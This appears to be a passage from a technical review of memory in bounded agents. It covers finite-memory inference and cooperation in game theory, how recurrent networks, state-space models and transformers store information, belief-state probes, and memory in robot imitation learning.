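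Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, examines what happens when the wait is shorter. An inspector, for example, has to decide whether a machine is sound. Sound machines pass every test, faulty ones pass half the time, and only one machine in ten is sound. A single failure proves that the machine is faulty. Each pass doubles the odds that it is sound, so after four passes the odds are 16 to 9 in favour. The inspector can decide as well as with a full record using only six memory states: one for "has failed", four for zero to three passes, and one for four or more. Hu proves that when there are two possible signals, a finite memory can match a full record only if one of the signals is conclusive.

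Even if sound machines sometimes fail a test, the best rule for an inspector with limited memory is still to condemn a machine permanently after one failure, provided such failures are rare enough. Hu calls this "information stubbornness". If one test in a million wrongly fails a sound machine, 19 further passes would cancel out the failure for someone with a full record, but the inspector with limited memory will ignore any number of passes.

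This differs from Wilson's result, in which the agent moves only one state at a time. Wilson keeps the strength of the signals fixed and lengthens the wait, while Hu keeps the expected wait fixed and makes one signal increasingly conclusive. Hu also finds that an agent should ignore a weak enough signal however long it expects to wait, at least when another signal is conclusive. The finding that agents ignore weak evidence therefore holds more generally than the finding that they move one state at a time.

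### Are these biases faults?

An agent with five memory states makes fewer errors in the long run if it is stubborn. A counter that leaves its end states only one time in a hundred is wrong 16.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for an ordinary counter that responds to every toss. This stubbornness can be called a fault only in comparison with an agent that remembers more.

But the advantage takes time to appear. If the agent has to answer after 50 tosses, the stubborn counter is wrong about 29% of the time, slightly more than the ordinary one. After 500 tosses, its error rate falls to about 20%. A rule that suits a long wait can therefore be a poor one for a laboratory session with a handful of signals. Wilson's defence of the biases works only if people carry habits from long problems into short ones.

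Limits other than memory produce the same biases. In Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, the agent can remember everything but loses a little of its payoff for each signal it reads. If each signal is right 60% of the time and the agent loses a hundredth of the prize for reading it, an agent that fixes the number of signals in advance should read 11, and will then be right 75% of the time. It ignores all later signals, so its first impressions determine its decision. If agents instead stop reading once they are sure enough, two with different starting beliefs can reach opposite conclusions. *Models of Imprecise Cognition (2026)*, a draft review, describes a third explanation, in which the brain represents information imprecisely and the biases may be the best response to that imprecision.

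We can't tell from a bias alone which limit caused it, but each limit suggests a different remedy. If people store too little, letting them keep notes should weaken the bias. If reading takes too much effort, notes won't help much, but shorter and clearer evidence should.

Wilson's model also assumes that the truth never changes. When it does change, old evidence goes out of date and stubbornness does more harm. For this case, Halpern and colleagues describe a family of simple automata that must choose an action after every signal. If the world changes rarely enough, the automata's performance approaches the best possible as their number of states grows. They also behave much as people did in a series of experimental tasks.

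### Cooperation between agents with small memories

Limited memory can also change how agents treat one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other 0. Suppose they play 100 rounds and both know it. In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and there are no later rounds for it to affect, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfect reasoners defect throughout and earn 100 each, though they would have earned 300 each by always cooperating.

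Halpern and colleagues describe two ways game theorists have modelled limited players. Abraham Neyman limited the size of the automaton a player could use, and Ariel Rubinstein penalized players for complexity.

Neyman showed in 1985 that a size limit can make cooperation stable. The automaton known as tit-for-tat has two states. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a 100-round game, the best reply to it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns one extra point. Defecting earlier also gains one point, but loses more when tit-for-tat defects in return. To defect only in round 100, a player must count the rounds, because the opponent's moves up to then are all the same. An automaton with 99 states or fewer must return to an earlier state by round 100, so it cooperates again as it did the first time. If both players are limited to between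 2 and 99 states, neither can improve on tit-for-tat when the other uses it, and two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round.

Counting to 100 takes only seven bits, so this version of the argument hardly explains why people cooperate. Neyman also proved that in long games, players can come close to full cooperation even with many more states than rounds. Broadly, each player makes the other follow a complicated pattern of moves, which uses up the states the other would need for counting.

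Cooperation can break down when players prefer to use less memory. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma that Rubinstein studied in 1986, players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few memory states as possible. When both play tit-for-tat, neither ever uses the state in which it defects. Either player can therefore drop that state and always cooperate without lowering its payoff, but then the other can defect for ever without being punished.

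The players can avoid this by using the threat once at the start. Consider an automaton that begins by defecting, switches to cooperating once the other player has defected too, and goes back to defecting if the other player defects again. Two copies of it defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Against this automaton, a player that always cooperates earns 0 a round, and one that always defects earns 2.5 on average, so each player needs both states to earn 3. This works if the players choose their automata once and for all, but Rubinstein required the choice to remain the best at every stage. After the first round neither player needs the defecting state, so both would drop it, and permanent cooperation becomes impossible.

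## How trained networks come to store some things and not others

The counters and automata described so far follow the best update rule for their size. For most real tasks nobody knows that rule, so engineers train a neural network, gradually adjusting its weights to improve its results. The designer chooses the form of the memory, and training determines what the network stores in it.

### Windows, fixed-size states and caches

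The simplest design is again a window of recent inputs. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, used the last four screen images (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, 2026). The work per step depends on the length of the window and not on the length of the session, but inputs older than the window have no effect. At 50 steps a second, four images would cover only the last 0.08 seconds of the drawer search. A longer window takes more computation, and in robots trained on human demonstrations it can make behaviour worse.

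A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, and rewrites it at each step using the old state and the new input. The best-known types are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). State-space models such as Mamba and models with "linear attention" use updates that are faster to train, but their state also has a fixed size. For all of these models, the work per step is constant. Information from any point in the past can remain in the state, but all of it has to share the same space, and the network can't recover what an update erases.

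Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, keep a cache that grows. For each token (a word or part of a word), every attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. To process a new token, the layer computes a query q, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where the weight wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ).

The key works like the label on a file and the value like its contents, so a later query can find a detail that had no obvious use when it came in. The computation per token and the memory used both grow with the length of the text. At token 100,000, each layer compares the query with about 100,000 keys. If a model has 32 layers and each stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the cache takes up 13 gigabytes by that point. The cache is part of the agent state, and only the limit on the context window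 makes such an agent bounded. A query may match the wrong entry well before a session reaches that limit. Once the session outgrows it, the program has to drop or summarise older text.

### The limits of a fixed-size state

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, compared these designs on copying. A network reads a random string, then a marker, and has to reproduce the string. Like the robot that had to repeat a random code, it needs a different state for each possible string. With D symbols and length L, there are Dᴸ strings, so a network with |S| states fails on a random one with probability at least

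1 − |S| ÷ Dᴸ.

Adding weights doesn't help, because the weights are the same whichever string the network has just read.

But this limit is often far higher than the input requires. A random string of 300 letters takes 300 × log₂ 26 ≈ 1,410 bits, while a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. The proof therefore can't explain most of Jelassi and colleagues' experimental results, in which networks with fixed-size states failed on strings that should have fitted.

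In one study, transformers with about 160 million weights learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as a Mamba model of similar size needed. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, a transformer with a specially designed position encoding copied strings of 1,000 symbols almost perfectly. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training.

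This transformer seemed to copy by looking up its last few symbols in the original string and writing whatever came next. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the string, accuracy began to fall only when the repeats reached five symbols. Random text rarely causes this problem, because the chance that any five-letter sequence occurs twice in 300 random letters is below 0.8%.

In another test, the networks had to find a short key in a string and write the symbols that followed it. When the key was given after the string, the networks with fixed-size states did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it was given first, they generalised perfectly to longer strings, because they only had to store the key and detect where it appeared. DeMem had the same advantage when it received the question before choosing a memory state.

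The gap also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. A transformer with 410 million weights looked up numbers in a phone book of 70 or more names more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size. Exact recall matters for only a small share of words, so a model can be poor at it and still predict text well on average.

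Developers have since built hybrids, in which most layers (the linear ones) have a fixed-size state and a few have full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that adding full-attention layers clearly improved recall but hardly affected general text prediction. It recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes two models with ratios of four to one and seven to one, and reports that hybrids match or beat pure transformers at retrieval. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers also help with retrieval by building the query that the full-attention layers use.

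The counting argument still applies to hybrids, because their remaining attention layers keep a growing cache. But this cache is smaller. If only one layer in eight had full attention, the 13-gigabyte cache would shrink to about 1.6 gigabytes, plus a fixed amount of memory for the other layers.

### How training selects what to keep

Training shapes what a network remembers only through the effect of that memory on later results. After a run, the training algorithm works backwards and calculates how a small change to each earlier state would have changed the outcome. In a recurrent network, each step back multiplies this signal by a factor that depends on the update rule. If the factor averages 0.9, only 0.04% of the signal is left after 75 steps, which is too little to train the network to retain an input from the start. If it averages 1.1, the signal grows about 1,270-fold and training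 becomes unstable. Engineers often cut the backward pass short to save computation, and then earlier steps get no signal.

Attention largely avoids this problem because a query connects directly to an old entry, however many steps lie between them. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tried another solution, a recurrent network whose main operation rotates the state without shrinking or stretching it. In some tasks, agents with such networks earned up to two or three times as much reward as agents with standard ones. In one of these tasks, a rover must judge distant rocks with an unreliable sensor.

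The training signal must also favour keeping the detail. A network may retain other details by accident, but its training does nothing to preserve them. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the reward while keeping the task the same. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, but the path didn't change, so an agent that remembered its mistakes could get further on each attempt.

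When agents were rewarded only for reaching the end of the path, every network with memory succeeded in 14–20% of trials. Some agents also received a bonus for seeing something new. Others received a small reward for each step forward, which directly encouraged them to remember the path. The table compares these results with those from a separate test, in which the agent saw ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse order.

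| Network | Path: reward at the end only | Path: with bonus for novelty | Path: reward for progress | Ten symbols in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 26% | 91% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% | 90% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 44% | 1% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% | 33% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

More frequent rewards alone did not help. When the agents could collect small rewards at a similar rate for returning to squares they already knew, the networks with memory succeeded in only 2–7% of trials. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path reduced success to zero for every network. The agents stayed on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out, so they never got the experience that could have taught them to remember the path.

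A third task required the agents to find an object near the start and remember which kind it was until they reached a fork. With a narrow field of view, the LSTM, GRU and RetNet agents did no better than guessing unless they received the bonus for novelty, which raised their success rate to 91–98%. They could remember that one bit of information, but without the bonus they had not learned to go and look at the object.

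The LSTM and GRU did best on the ten symbols but, among networks with memory, worst on the path, so these results don't support a single ranking of the networks by memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues also trained every network with the same settings, which may have suited some better than others, and they measured success without examining what the networks' states contained.

### Keeping information and replacing it

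An agent also has to discard information that has gone out of date. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested this with a maze they call the Endless T-Maze. At the start of each corridor, a signal tells the agent whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new signal cancels the old one, so one bit of memory is enough for any number of corridors. An agent that guessed would get through three corridors one time in eight, and ten about one time in a thousand.

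The researchers compared an LSTM with three newer designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade over time. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) strengthens or weakens parts of a stored grid of numbers. GTrXL is a transformer adapted to reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for corridors five steps long and for corridors of random length up to five steps.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
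|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% | 0% |
| One, random length | 100% | 92% | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| Ten, random length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With corridors of random length up to ten, FFM always got through one corridor but never through three. It could keep a signal but not replace it at unpredictable times. The LSTM succeeded at least 98% of the time in 14 of the 16 settings tested.

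An LSTM updates each number c in its memory by the rule

c′ = f × c + i × g,

where g is the new content, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. If f is near 1 and i near 0, the old content stays. If a new signal pushes f towards 0 and i towards 1, the new content replaces it. FFM's traces fade according to a more rigid rule, which may suit corridors of equal length. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the learned forget gate f explains the LSTM's success. In line with this, a recurrent network without gates solved only some of the fixed-length mazes. A GRU, which has two gates, did better, and the LSTM, which has three, coped best with unfamiliar corridor lengths.

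GTrXL did no better than guessing even with one corridor, so we can learn little from its results about replacing information. The researchers attribute this failure to unstable training when rewards are rare. But other evidence suggests that transformers have trouble with this kind of task. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers failed to reliably track a small, changing value in sequences unlike those in training, while LSTMs tracked it easily. A transformer's cache keeps the outdated value along with the new one, and the query has to pick out the right one every time.

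All five designs scored zero on a harder task, in which the agent had to find three coloured cubes one after another on a five-by-five grid while cubes it wasn't looking for sometimes jumped to new positions. The agent had to change one entry in its memory without changing the others. The LSTM found even a single cube only 52% of the time, so its success in the maze doesn't extend to every kind of memory. The zero scores don't show which part of the task caused the failure.

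### When forgetting makes room

An agent that keeps learning for years has the same problem with its weights, which hold its general knowledge of the world. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) propose that such an agent should aim for the highest long-run average reward it can get with a limited amount of computation per step. By this standard, the agent loses nothing by forgetting something that will never be useful again, and loses little by forgetting something it can quickly relearn.

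They give the example of an agent that sees a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. Each digit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with plenty of memory can estimate p and then stop learning. An agent with only one bit of memory can store the latest digit and rely on its prior expectation of p. If p is 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 otherwise, the one-bit agent always predicts a change and is right 58% of the time on average, compared with 90% for an agent that has learned p. The one-bit agent replaces its memory at every step, even though p never changes.

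Kumar and colleagues also divide the loss from limited memory into two parts. For a prediction task whose statistics stay the same over time, and an agent that makes the best use of what it stores, the loss is

I(F; s | s′, o) + I(F; o | s′).

F stands for the future observations, s and s′ for the old and new agent states, and o for the latest observation. I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X and Y share beyond what Z provides. The left-hand term measures forgetting, meaning useful information that was in the old state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The other term measures useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to take in. Once the state is full, an agent can often reduce one term only by increasing the other.

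In one experiment, agents learned to recognise handwritten digits in a long series of tasks. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own way and reassigned the labels. One task came up every second time, and the others appeared only once. An agent that could store only 1,000 past examples forgot the tasks that never returned, while one with room for a million remembered them. The two agents had nearly the same average accuracy.

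Another agent erased both its weights and its stored examples after every task. This reduced its accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but had little effect when they lasted 20,000, because relearning took up only a small part of each task. When the network had just ten units in each hidden layer, the agent that erased everything did better than the one that didn't, which gradually became worse at learning new tasks.

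These experiments show that the common practice of testing an agent on all its old tasks can overstate the value of memory. They don't show how much a real agent can safely forget, because the researchers decided in advance which tasks would return. A household robot can't be sure whether someone will ask about the scissors again.

### Belief states inside transformers

A transformer with the whole text in its cache does not need to maintain a summary, because it could look up whatever each prediction requires. Researchers have nevertheless found something like belief states inside transformers.

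Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each move. A perfect predictor needs only the belief state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to read the belief state from the transformers' internal activity. In one case the possible beliefs form a fractal, and the probe recovered its shape. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two hidden Markov models influenced each other, and probes of a single transformer accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the beliefs about each model.

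In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in six openly available language models that had not been specially trained for the task. Each language model read 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, the best probes accounted for 83–99% of the variation in the correct beliefs.

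The researchers tested whether the models used this information by replacing the belief encoded at the last ten positions with a different one. The predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief produced no such shift.

But the models' predictions were less impressive than the probe scores. For Qwen3.5-9B, they were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Probes can also find patterns that a network doesn't encode, and sequences with only short-range patterns often gave surprisingly high scores. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns of a related error. Several internal features, each responding to a different range of a variable, can together form the geometric shape expected of beliefs without representing any mixture of possibilities.

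Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values slightly altered its choice of words. The variable kept each value for about 20 tokens on average and then moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the documents and used a probe to read the transformer's estimate of the variable.

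The probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the correct belief and identified the current value 58% of the time. An ideal observer that knew exactly how the text was generated identified it 76% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, the probe accounted for 41% of the variation on the same test documents. Most of the first probe's 49% therefore came from recognising each value's effect on the words, and only a small part came from learning the order of the ring.

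The first transformer had still learned that order. Jerpelea averaged its internal activity for each of the eight values and found that, of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange the values in a ring, the true one fitted the averages best. But the ring was not prominent, which Jerpelea attributes to the variable's small effect on the text. Each token carried only about 0.1 bits of evidence about the variable, and most of the network's activity represented ordinary features of language.

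## Robots: when more history makes behaviour worse

A robot needs less memory if it can look again. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1991 that robots should keep very little internal state and rely on their sensors instead. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." Earlier robots had built a detailed model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. A US military project of the 1980s tried this with a vehicle meant to drive itself along a paved road. It failed because the engineers couldn't recover accurate three-dimensional road models from the camera images. Two teams then got vehicles to drive by finding the road in each new image and steering to stay on it.

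Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, fetched drink cans from offices. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its control modules sent one another no messages. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. Someone could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. The can served as a one-bit memory. At doorways Herbert followed one set of turning rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, and this led it back to where it had started. Herbert did each part of the job many times, but Brooks reports only one demonstration of the whole.

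### Storing memory in the world

Merged histories stay merged until a new observation separates them, and a robot can act to produce that observation. If the drawer-searching robot leaves each searched drawer open, its cameras show where it has already looked. A memoryless policy that opens any shut drawer then finds the key in 3.5 openings on average, the same average as a robot with six internal marks.

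This kind of memory takes up no storage, but other people and objects can interfere with it. Somebody may shut a drawer, or an open top drawer may hide the lower ones from the overhead camera. Some actions, such as typing digits on a keypad, also leave no visible trace. Brooks accepted that robots sometimes need internal records. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, from the same laboratory, built a map of landmarks in an office and used it to return to them. How much a robot has to store depends on the task, as the theory of minimal robot brains suggests.

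### Learning the wrong lesson from demonstrations

Brooks's group mostly programmed its robots by hand, but many robots now learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict the person's next action from what the robot observes. The obvious way to add memory is to give the network past images as well as the current one. This often makes the robot behave worse, even though a perfect learner could ignore any images that didn't help.

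*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the problem using the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. When the same network drives, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so it never starts to brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians, and it drives better.

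They tested this by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, a network trained on these screens predicted an expert's moves better than one trained on ordinary screens, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Adding the car's past positions improved predictions on unseen demonstrations, but the car drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. Interventions and collisions varied widely between runs, so the distance is the clearer result.

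A network can often work out the previous action from two successive images, even if no screen displays it. It may then learn to repeat that action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the "copycat problem". Suppose a driver waits 20 seconds at a red light and then drives for 10 seconds, and a network predicts "brake" or "accelerate" 50 times a second. If it always repeats the driver's last action, it makes one mistake in about 1,500 predictions, when the light turns green. The last action is good evidence about the next one in the demonstrations because it came from a competent driver. But when the network is driving, it repeats its own last action, so once it brakes at a red light, it never accelerates again.

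According to Wen and colleagues, this happens when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover past actions from its input. They trained policies on the last two observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the trained policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.018 for the policy and 0.69 for the expert. Some of this gap may be harmless, since a network tends to average out random variation in an expert's movements. But the policy generally earned a smaller share of the expert's reward in tasks with larger gaps, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

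Their remedy was to train the policy alongside a second network that learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training penalises the policy when this prediction succeeds, which pushes it to discard information about the previous action. The second network also receives the correct next action as input, so discarding information that the two actions share doesn't reduce the penalty.

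Copying is only one of many coincidences a network can learn to rely on, and longer histories contain more of them. Suppose a robot could be in 100 distinguishable situations. Five past images could then form up to 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. Most would never occur, but 200 demonstrations of 90 seconds each contain at most 900,000 steps, and neighbouring steps look nearly the same. The demonstrations also come from people who mostly succeed, so when the robot fumbles a handle, its history is unlike any in its training, and the coincidence it relied on may no longer hold.

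### Keeping only a few key frames

Sobol Mark and colleagues tackle this by giving the robot fewer histories to tell apart. Their method, Big Picture Policies, shows the policy its current view and a few *key frames*, which are images from moments that matter for the task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, is used to choose them. During a drawer search, the system queries Google's Gemini 3 Pro once a second to check whether either wrist camera shows an open drawer, and saves a key frame when the answer changes from no to yes. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so during training the researchers hid every key frame less than three seconds old.

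A robot that misses the handle twice before opening drawer 1 gets much the same key frame as one that succeeds at once, so the policy can treat the two histories alike. The demonstrator also always finished one cabinet before starting the other, and worked through each from top to bottom or bottom to top. These rules allow only 37 of the 1,957 possible orders of opening drawers, including unfinished searches. If the key was in each drawer equally often, about 33 of the 200 demonstrations reached the sixth drawer, or roughly four for each of the eight complete orders. The demonstrations therefore cover the complete orders thinly, but far better than they cover raw image histories.

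The researchers compared four versions of a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random actions and refines them into a plan, in this case 50 actions covering one second. The first version received only the current view. The second, "plain history", also received evenly spaced past images, which for the drawer search meant five images over the last 25 seconds. The third used past-token prediction, which trains the network to reconstruct its past actions from the same images. The fourth used key frames. Besides the drawer search, the robot had to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and press a button, swap the mug in a coffee machine for another, and take apart a stack of three pieces and rebuild it in the same order.

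| What the policy used | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle (score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view only | 11.1% | 40% | 0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Plain history | 0% | 25% | 5% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Past-token prediction | 0% | 35% | 40% | 52% | 31.8% |
| Key frames | 33.3% | 65% | 60% | 56% | 53.6% |

On average, plain history was slightly worse than no history. Key frames did best on every task, but the averages mix two kinds of measurement. The puzzle score counts partial completion, and the robot finished the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials with either key frames or past-token prediction, and never with the other two methods. If only complete puzzles count, the four averages become about 13%, 7.5%, 21.5% and 42%, and the key-frame robot is still well ahead.

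The results for single tasks are less certain. The drawer search also had 18 trials per method, and key frames succeeded six times (33.3%), no memory twice (11.1%) and plain history not at all. If two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as six to two would arise by chance about 23% of the time, and one as large as six to none about 2% of the time. The drawer search is therefore fairly good evidence that key frames beat plain history, but only weak evidence that they beat no memory.

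The drawer comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better images and how much from keeping them longer. A key frame stays available for the whole search, while the plain-history window drops everything older than 25 seconds. At about 15 seconds a drawer, the window covers roughly the last two drawers, which is enough to continue an orderly search, but a few failed grasps can push both out.

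### How the robots failed

Without history, the robots made the mistakes expected of memoryless policies. They opened and shut the same drawer repeatedly, moved the same puzzle piece back and forth, or pressed the button after one handful of marshmallows.

With plain history, the robots had trouble with the movements themselves. They missed grasps, stalled after opening a drawer, and dropped objects in the wrong place. In the marshmallow task, a robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp while already holding marshmallows. Sobol Mark and colleagues interpret this as the robot replaying sequences from the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras showed.

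The key-frame robot searched the drawers methodically and usually tried again after a failed grasp. Most of its remaining failures came from gaps in the training data. In the drawer search, it sometimes dropped the key inside a drawer, which had never happened in a demonstration, or repeatedly failed to open one. Better memory would not prevent these failures. Less often, the vision-language model mistook an empty-handed drop for a real one, so the robot pressed the button too early. In the mug task, the model's answer sometimes arrived after the robot had to choose what to do.

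### Is missing experience really the cause?

If the network failed because it didn't extract the relevant information from its history, training it to do so should help. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a robot typed the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions changed every time. The robot had to keep track of how many digits it had entered, because a 1 could be followed by 1, 2 or 3. The researchers gave a plain-history network extra training in predicting this number, which is all the memory the task requires.

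The network became better at predicting the number in demonstrations it hadn't seen, but worse at predicting it during the robot's own attempts. The share of digits the robot entered correctly fell from about 56% to 19%, so an engineer who tested the network's memory only on demonstrations would have picked the worse robot. The network had apparently learned to count using cues that were reliable only when an expert was typing.

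If missing experience is the cause, more varied experience should help. In the mug task, the researchers trained robots on up to 900 demonstrations, compared with 200 in the main experiment. The extra demonstrations at first made the plain-history robot worse, perhaps because they came from people with different habits, but with enough of them it caught up with the key-frame robot. This supports the explanation, but the mug task is an easy test of memory because the robot only has to remember which of two mugs started in the machine. A six-drawer search involves many more histories and could need far more data.

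Training the network to predict longer plans also helped. When the researchers trained a plain-history network to predict 10 actions at a time instead of 50, its performance fell sharply, while a network that received the true count directly was hardly affected. Repeating the last action is probably a good guess for a few steps but a poor one for 50, so training on longer predictions discourages copying. The robot did better after training on longer plans even when it carried out only 10 actions of each plan.

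### Training a robot to reconstruct its past actions

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced past-token prediction and found that diffusion policies have the opposite of the copycat problem. Its measure divides the error in predicting an expert's actions from earlier actions by the same error for the robot. A copycat scores above 1 because its actions are easier to predict than the expert's. Older *regression policies*, which output a single best guess, scored above 1, but diffusion policies, which refine a random plan, scored far below it. This suggests that the diffusion policies' actions depended too little on their earlier ones.

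The remedy is therefore nearly the reverse of the one Wen and colleagues proposed. The network has to output its past actions along with its future ones, which encourages it to keep track of what it has done. As a check while the robot is running, the policy can also draw up several plans, each with its own reconstruction of the past, and choose the one whose reconstruction best matches what the robot did. On three difficult tasks, choosing among five plans instead of using just one raised success by about 5%.

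The table gives success rates in simulation. Policies with no history received the current and previous images, and the others received 16 images by default.

| Task | Diffusion: none | Diffusion: plain history | Diffusion: past-token prediction | Regression: none | Regression: plain history | Regression: past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 64% | 31% | 40% |
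| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 19% | 78% | 74% |
| Tool Hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 14% | 40% | 41% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 48% | 51% | 63% |
| Return a block | 28% | 20% | 98% | 43% | 100% | 99% |
| Long Square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 0% | 89% | 90% |

Plain history made the diffusion policies worse on all six tasks, but it made the regression policies better on five. In "Return a block", where the arm has to put a block back exactly where it found it, a regression policy with plain history succeeded every time. So the same extra images can help or hurt imitation, depending on the kind of network.

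The diffusion policies may have collapsed partly because Torne and colleagues, to save computation, trained the network's image-processing part on short histories and then froze it. In the password simulation, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing this part lowered a plain-history policy's score from 55.5% to 43.5%. That is a substantial drop, but much smaller than a fall from 60% to zero.

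On real robots, past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time across four tasks, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with plain history almost never succeeded on three of the four. But in the later drawer search, past-token prediction scored zero. Sobol Mark and colleagues explain that past movements can be the wrong thing to remember there, because the arm pulls back from a drawer both when the drawer is empty and when the gripper slips off the handle. A robot that remembers only its arm's movements can't tell these cases apart, though it should go on to the next drawer if the first was empty and try the same drawer again if the gripper slipped.

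### Using the vision-language model only in training

With key frames, the robot has to wait for a large model while it works. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by using such models only in training. One model marks important events in the recorded demonstrations, such as a gripper passing over a bowl, and another points to the relevant objects. The program collects the small image patches around those points, from both past events and the present view. A memory network then learns to compress everything the robot has seen into a short list of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct the patches. Finally, the researchers freeze the memory network and train a diffusion policy on its output and the robot's joint readings.

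The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 100 trials each, and on a real robot, with 20 trials. In one simulation, the robot had to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl, where it could no longer see them, and then press a button. In another, it watched a second robot hide a cube in one of three drawers and had to open that drawer. In the third, it lifted a bar by the middle, saw which way it tilted, and had to choose a better grip. The real robot had to divide two or four cubes equally between two boxes that its camera couldn't see into.

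Workspace Models succeeded 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for a version of the key-frame method. They took 49 milliseconds to plan the next movements, compared with about 200 for key frames and 41 for a policy with almost no history.

In the drawer and bar simulations, all of the key-frame robot's failures were in control. For example, it chose the right drawer but froze while opening it or just missed the handle. Dashora and colleagues trace part of the problem to timing. The robot still made mistakes when they chose the key frames at exactly the right moments in both training and testing. Varying the moments slightly during training helped a lot, but varying them widely made performance worse. With perfect timing, the policy apparently depended on exactly how each key frame looked, whereas the workspace memory changes gradually as an event unfolds.

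Success in the simulations also depended on what the memory network had to reconstruct. It averaged 94% for the relevant patches, 84% for only the positions of the relevant objects, and 64% for a summary of the whole image. The whole-image version never succeeded in the cube task. A short memory that has to cover the entire scene may have too little room for the cube's exact position.

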